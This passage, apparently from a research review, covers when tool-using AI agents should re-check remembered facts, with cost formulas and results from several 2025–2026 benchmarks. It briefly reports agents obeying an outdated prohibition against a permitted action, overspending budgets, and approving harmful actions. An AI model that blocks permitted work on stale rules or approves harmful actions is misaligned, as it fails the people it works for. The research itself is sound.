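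Wang, Wang and colleagues built AMV-Guard, a gate that estimates these quantities before each action that changes something. They tested it in ToolSandbox, an existing environment for tool-using agents, with outdated memories, noisy checks and some facts that no check could verify. AMV-Guard used 1.22 cost units on checks, compared with 1.98 for a policy of checking everything, and task success was about the same (73.9% and 74.6%, respectively). Agents that never checked succeeded in 68.2% of tasks. AMV-Guard approved no harmful actions, while the policy of checking everything had a harmful-approval rate of 23.7%. AMV-Guard was safer partly because it allowed fewer of the proposed actions (44.2%, compared with 62.7%).

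### The share of changed tasks that makes checking pay

The same reasoning applies to a benchmark. Suppose that a task is worth one point, that each check costs *k* points, and that the value changes in a share *f* of the tasks. An agent that never checks but makes no other mistakes scores 1 − *f* on average. One that checks once per task scores 1 − *k*. Checking therefore pays when

*f* > *k*.

In a fixed environment *f* is zero, so any penalty for checking favours an agent that never checks. If *k* reflects real costs, it equals *c*/*L*, and the condition is the earlier rule with the share of changed tasks in place of the probability. With a ten-cent check and a $50 mistake, checking is worthwhile when more than one task in 500 contains a change.

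Real agents sometimes notice a change without being prompted, and failed attempts also use up model calls. The calendar and task-list tests by Xu and colleagues show how to allow for both. When the documentation was complete, their instruction to read it, placed in the request, raised success after a change by 53 percentage points. It added 0.7 model calls per task when nothing had changed and saved 0.3 when something had. If a failed task costs as much as *m* model calls, the instruction pays when

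0.53*fm* > 0.7(1 − *f*) − 0.3*f*, or *f* > 0.7 ÷ (1 + 0.53*m*).

If a failure is as bad as making 20 model calls, re-checking is worthwhile when at least about 6% of tasks change. If a failure is as bad as 100 calls, that threshold drops to about 1.3%. Reading back the result has a higher threshold because it uses more than twice as many model calls.

### Why a test must count needless checks

Making the value change in every task creates the opposite problem. Let *h* be the share of changed tasks in which an agent checks, and *a* the share of unchanged tasks in which it does. Its average score is

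1 − *f*(1 − *h*) − *k*[*fh* + (1 − *f*)*a*].

If every task contains a change, *f* is 1 and *a* drops out of the formula. An agent that reopens every page before every action then scores as well as one that reopens only the pages that are likely to change. If no task contains a change, *h* drops out instead. A test needs both kinds of task to measure how well an agent chooses when to re-check.

Mixing the tasks still does not expose needless checks when each check lowers the score only slightly. With *k* = 0.002, an agent that always checks scores 0.998 at any value of *f*. That score is fair if checking really uses so few resources. If it uses more, the test has to deduct a realistic amount for each check or report *a* separately. Huang and colleagues make needless look-ups count against an agent by limiting what it can spend in each application.

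*EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent can overspend and still score well on average. Each action in its 304 tasks has a price, from 18 units for a local search to 260 for an automated research tool and 520 for a human expert. In 82 of the tasks, the agent should avoid needless spending. The other 222 include the tasks that call for expensive research or a stronger model. Two scripted policies that always chose the expensive option got 76.3% and 73.0% of all tasks right, but only 12.2% and 0% of the tasks in the first group. The paper therefore also reports the lower of an agent's two group scores.

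These scripts had access to the answers, so they test the scoring and can't be compared with real agents. Three language models that used the priced tools had lower-group scores of at most 7.3%, and they failed in different ways. Gemini 2.5 Pro exceeded its budget on 99% of the questions that a cheap search could answer. GPT-5.4 never used the research tool on the 115 questions that required it. With the budget raised enough to cover expensive research, GPT-5.4 used it in only 3% of tasks. The tasks concern insufficient rather than outdated evidence, but a test of re-checking could use the same scoring.

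### Agents' sense of elapsed time

To apply the rule, an agent has to know how old its information is. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents take elapsed time into account. The team wrote 1,864 conversations in which the user's last question asks about information a tool has already returned, on subjects ranging from share prices to published regulations. Each conversation has three versions, with a short, medium or long gap before the last question. At least five people judged whether the assistant should call the tool again or answer directly, and the team kept the 3,016 cases in which the judges showed a clear preference.

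The score gives equal weight to missed and needless calls:

alignment = ½[*h* + (1 − *a*)].

Here *h* is the rate at which the model calls the tool when people want it to, and *a* is the rate at which it does so when they don't. A model that always calls the tool scores 50%, and so does one that never calls it.

Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just over 55%, as expected when nothing in the prompt showed how much time had passed. With a timestamp on every message, no model exceeded 65%. Most models called the tool more often in both kinds of case, so the timestamps made them more cautious but not much better at telling the cases apart. They also called the tool more in longer conversations, with or without timestamps, as if judging elapsed time by the number of messages. Alibaba's Qwen3 models mentioned timestamps in their written reasoning in only 1% to 3% of cases.

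A general reminder to consider elapsed time had little effect. Detailed instructions with examples substantially helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini but did little for most other models. Additional training on the human preferences greatly improved small open models on scenarios that were not in the training set.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. The test also measures agreement with people's preferences, not the harm from mistakes. The annotators had to guess at the harm from a wrong answer (*L*), the cost of a tool call (*c*) and the rate of change. But the team had removed the cases on which people were unsure, so ambiguity is a less likely explanation for the low scores.

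### Choosing what to check with a limited budget

An agent that can check only a few of its many stored facts also has to decide which ones to look up. If every check takes the same effort, it should start with the facts with the largest *PL*.

*When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tests this choice with a business scenario. An agent inherits six one-line notes, one of which forbids a certain discount because an earlier trial lost customers. A later record withdrew the ban, but the note still includes it. The agent names the notes it wants to check, and the archive returns each note's source and any newer record that replaces it. A competitor then cuts its price, which makes the forbidden discount tempting, and the agent must choose what to do.

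In the main run, with two checks allowed, six Claude and GPT models checked the prohibition in 20.1% of episodes. When Nakayashiki removed only the prohibition from the note, the models checked that note in 66.9% of episodes. After the prohibition had lapsed, 77.3% of decisions still followed it. In all 32 episodes in which the agents' own checks reached the newer record, they chose the action it supported. When the experimenter used one of the two checks on the right note, decisions supported by the newer record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. Ten other models, nine from developers new to the study, showed the same pattern.

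A separate experiment varied the number of checks.

| Checks allowed, out of six notes | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes in which agents checked the prohibition | 5.3% | 17.0% | 41.7% | 88.7% |
| Expected from random choice | 16.7% | 33.3% | 50.0% | 66.7% |

The agents were evidently willing to check the prohibition but gave other notes priority. A test would have found little wrong if it allowed four checks, but would have suggested that agents hardly ever question an inherited rule if it allowed two.

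Adding the date of the latest source record to each note did not measurably help. Telling agents to prefer notes that state a limit on one of the possible actions worked much better. In a version with three such notes, this instruction raised the number of decisions that matched the current record from 16 of 150 to all 150. This fits the rule, since a mistaken prohibition does harm when it blocks the best action. However, the outdated note was itself one that limited the tempting action, so the instruction would help less if the outdated fact were an ordinary figure in another note. Nakayashiki cautions that the experiment does not show how often such prohibitions become outdated in practice, so the agents' choices may be reasonable on average.

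Song and Cai (2026), in *Ask the World Before Acting*, built a method called EnvProbe that decides both when to query the environment again and what to ask about. Before each action, it gives every stored fact a score, which is the sum of four numbers between 0 and 1:

- how important the fact is to the task
- how directly the next action depends on it
- how long ago the agent last verified it
- how uncertain the agent reports being about it

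If the highest score passes a threshold and the agent has checks left, it looks up the fact with that score and plans again. Each check uses up one of a fixed number of steps.

Song and Cai tested EnvProbe with GPT-4o mini in three small simulated worlds. In a world of tools that depend on one another, 43.1% of the agent's stored facts were right at the end, compared with 31.3% when it checked at regular intervals. In two worlds with moving objects and changing routes, the figures were 34.1% and 30.3%. Accuracy in the tool world fell by 15.9 percentage points when the score left out the fact's importance, by 12.1 when it left out the next action's dependence on the fact, and by 2.6 when it left out the time since the last check.

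Leaving out the agent's reported uncertainty raised accuracy by 5.8 points, probably because an agent can be confident about an outdated fact. But it also lowered task success from 20.5% to 8.2%. Each check takes the place of an action, so an agent with more accurate knowledge can still fail to finish its task.

The evidence for EnvProbe's advantage is weaker than these gains suggest. In the tool world, the logs record no EnvProbe check that corrected a wrong fact, which Song and Cai attribute to limitations of the scorer. The gain of almost 12 points there is therefore hard to interpret. In one comparison covering the other two worlds, an agent that never checked was more accurate than EnvProbe (38.7% against 34.1%), although the two figures may come from different runs. In a ToolSandbox test by Wang, Wang and colleagues, an adapted version of EnvProbe spent slightly more than the policy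 of checking everything and had a harmful-approval rate of 49.0%.

### What remembering costs

Storing a fact also costs money, because software has to extract it, save it and add it to later prompts. In *When Does Memory Help?*, Mishra and Mishra (2026) measured these costs over 23,440 episodes of customer support, IT operations and personal assistance. About half of the tasks required a fact, such as an agreed refund, that was available only from an earlier episode.

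The table gives the average cost of a simple customer-support task and the success rates on tasks where the relevant fact had changed since the agent first learned it. The ranges cover three models and all three kinds of work.

| Memory | Cost per task, in US cents | Success after a fact was revised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.046 | 0–5% |
| Store of separate facts, overwritten when they change | 0.066 | 70–100% |
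| Search for similar passages in past episodes | 0.073 | 30–95% |
| Summary, rewritten after each episode | 0.095 | 80–100% |
| Full record of past episodes | 0.126 | 100% |

Memory raised the cost of every customer-support task, including those that did not need it. In IT operations, a fact store added about 0.03 cents per task when a language model extracted the facts and the team included those calls in the cost. The store had seemed to save money when it used hand-written extraction patterns.

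Memory is worth using when a task's value exceeds the break-even point, which is the extra cost divided by the gain in success. For tasks that depended on one earlier fact, the break-even point was about 0.02 to 0.03 cents with the cheapest memory for each kind of work and 0.06 to 0.08 cents with the full record. Almost any useful task is worth more than that, so reliability matters more than cost. However, the full record costs more as the history grows, and the test had only four to six episodes per history.

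Search did badly after revisions because it can return the old and new values together without showing which is current. In one set of runs, the retrieved text contained the current value in 55 cases, and the agent acted on it in 30 of them. The true figure may be somewhat higher than 30, since the program that traced these values sometimes missed ones the agent had reformatted. Combining search with the fact store did worse than the fact store alone because search reintroduced outdated values.

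Claude Opus 4.8 failed in a different way. Even with the full record, it completed only 75% of the customer-support tasks with a revised fact. It quoted the revised refund correctly but asked for a supervisor's confirmation, because the only evidence for the new amount was the user's claim. The test counts this as a failure, although declining can be the right choice when a wrong refund would be expensive and the agent cannot reliably check the amount.

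The experiment does not compare the cost of remembering with the cost of re-checking, because its agents could not look the facts up again. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison with agents that publish software packages and other objects. Each verification costs one unit, which an agent can save by remembering that the object passed before. But a package that passed may depend on a signing key that someone has since revoked, and the notice of the revocation mentions only the key. Agents whose memory stored facts separately published 62% of the objects that had become invalid in this way.

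Their system, Tether, stores each verdict's dependencies. When the memory records that a dependency has failed or has a newer version, Tether marks the verdict as unsettled, and the agent checks again. Agents with Tether published 0.3% of the invalid objects and made 37% fewer checks than agents that verified everything. Discarding every stored verdict after any failure was equally safe but took 32% more checks than Tether. In the rule, a revoked key makes *P* high for the packages that depend on the key and leaves *P* unchanged for the rest, however old their verdicts are. The saving depends on recording the dependencies. When users mentioned them in a different conversation from the verdicts, agents with Tether published 9.4% to 22.1% of the invalid objects.
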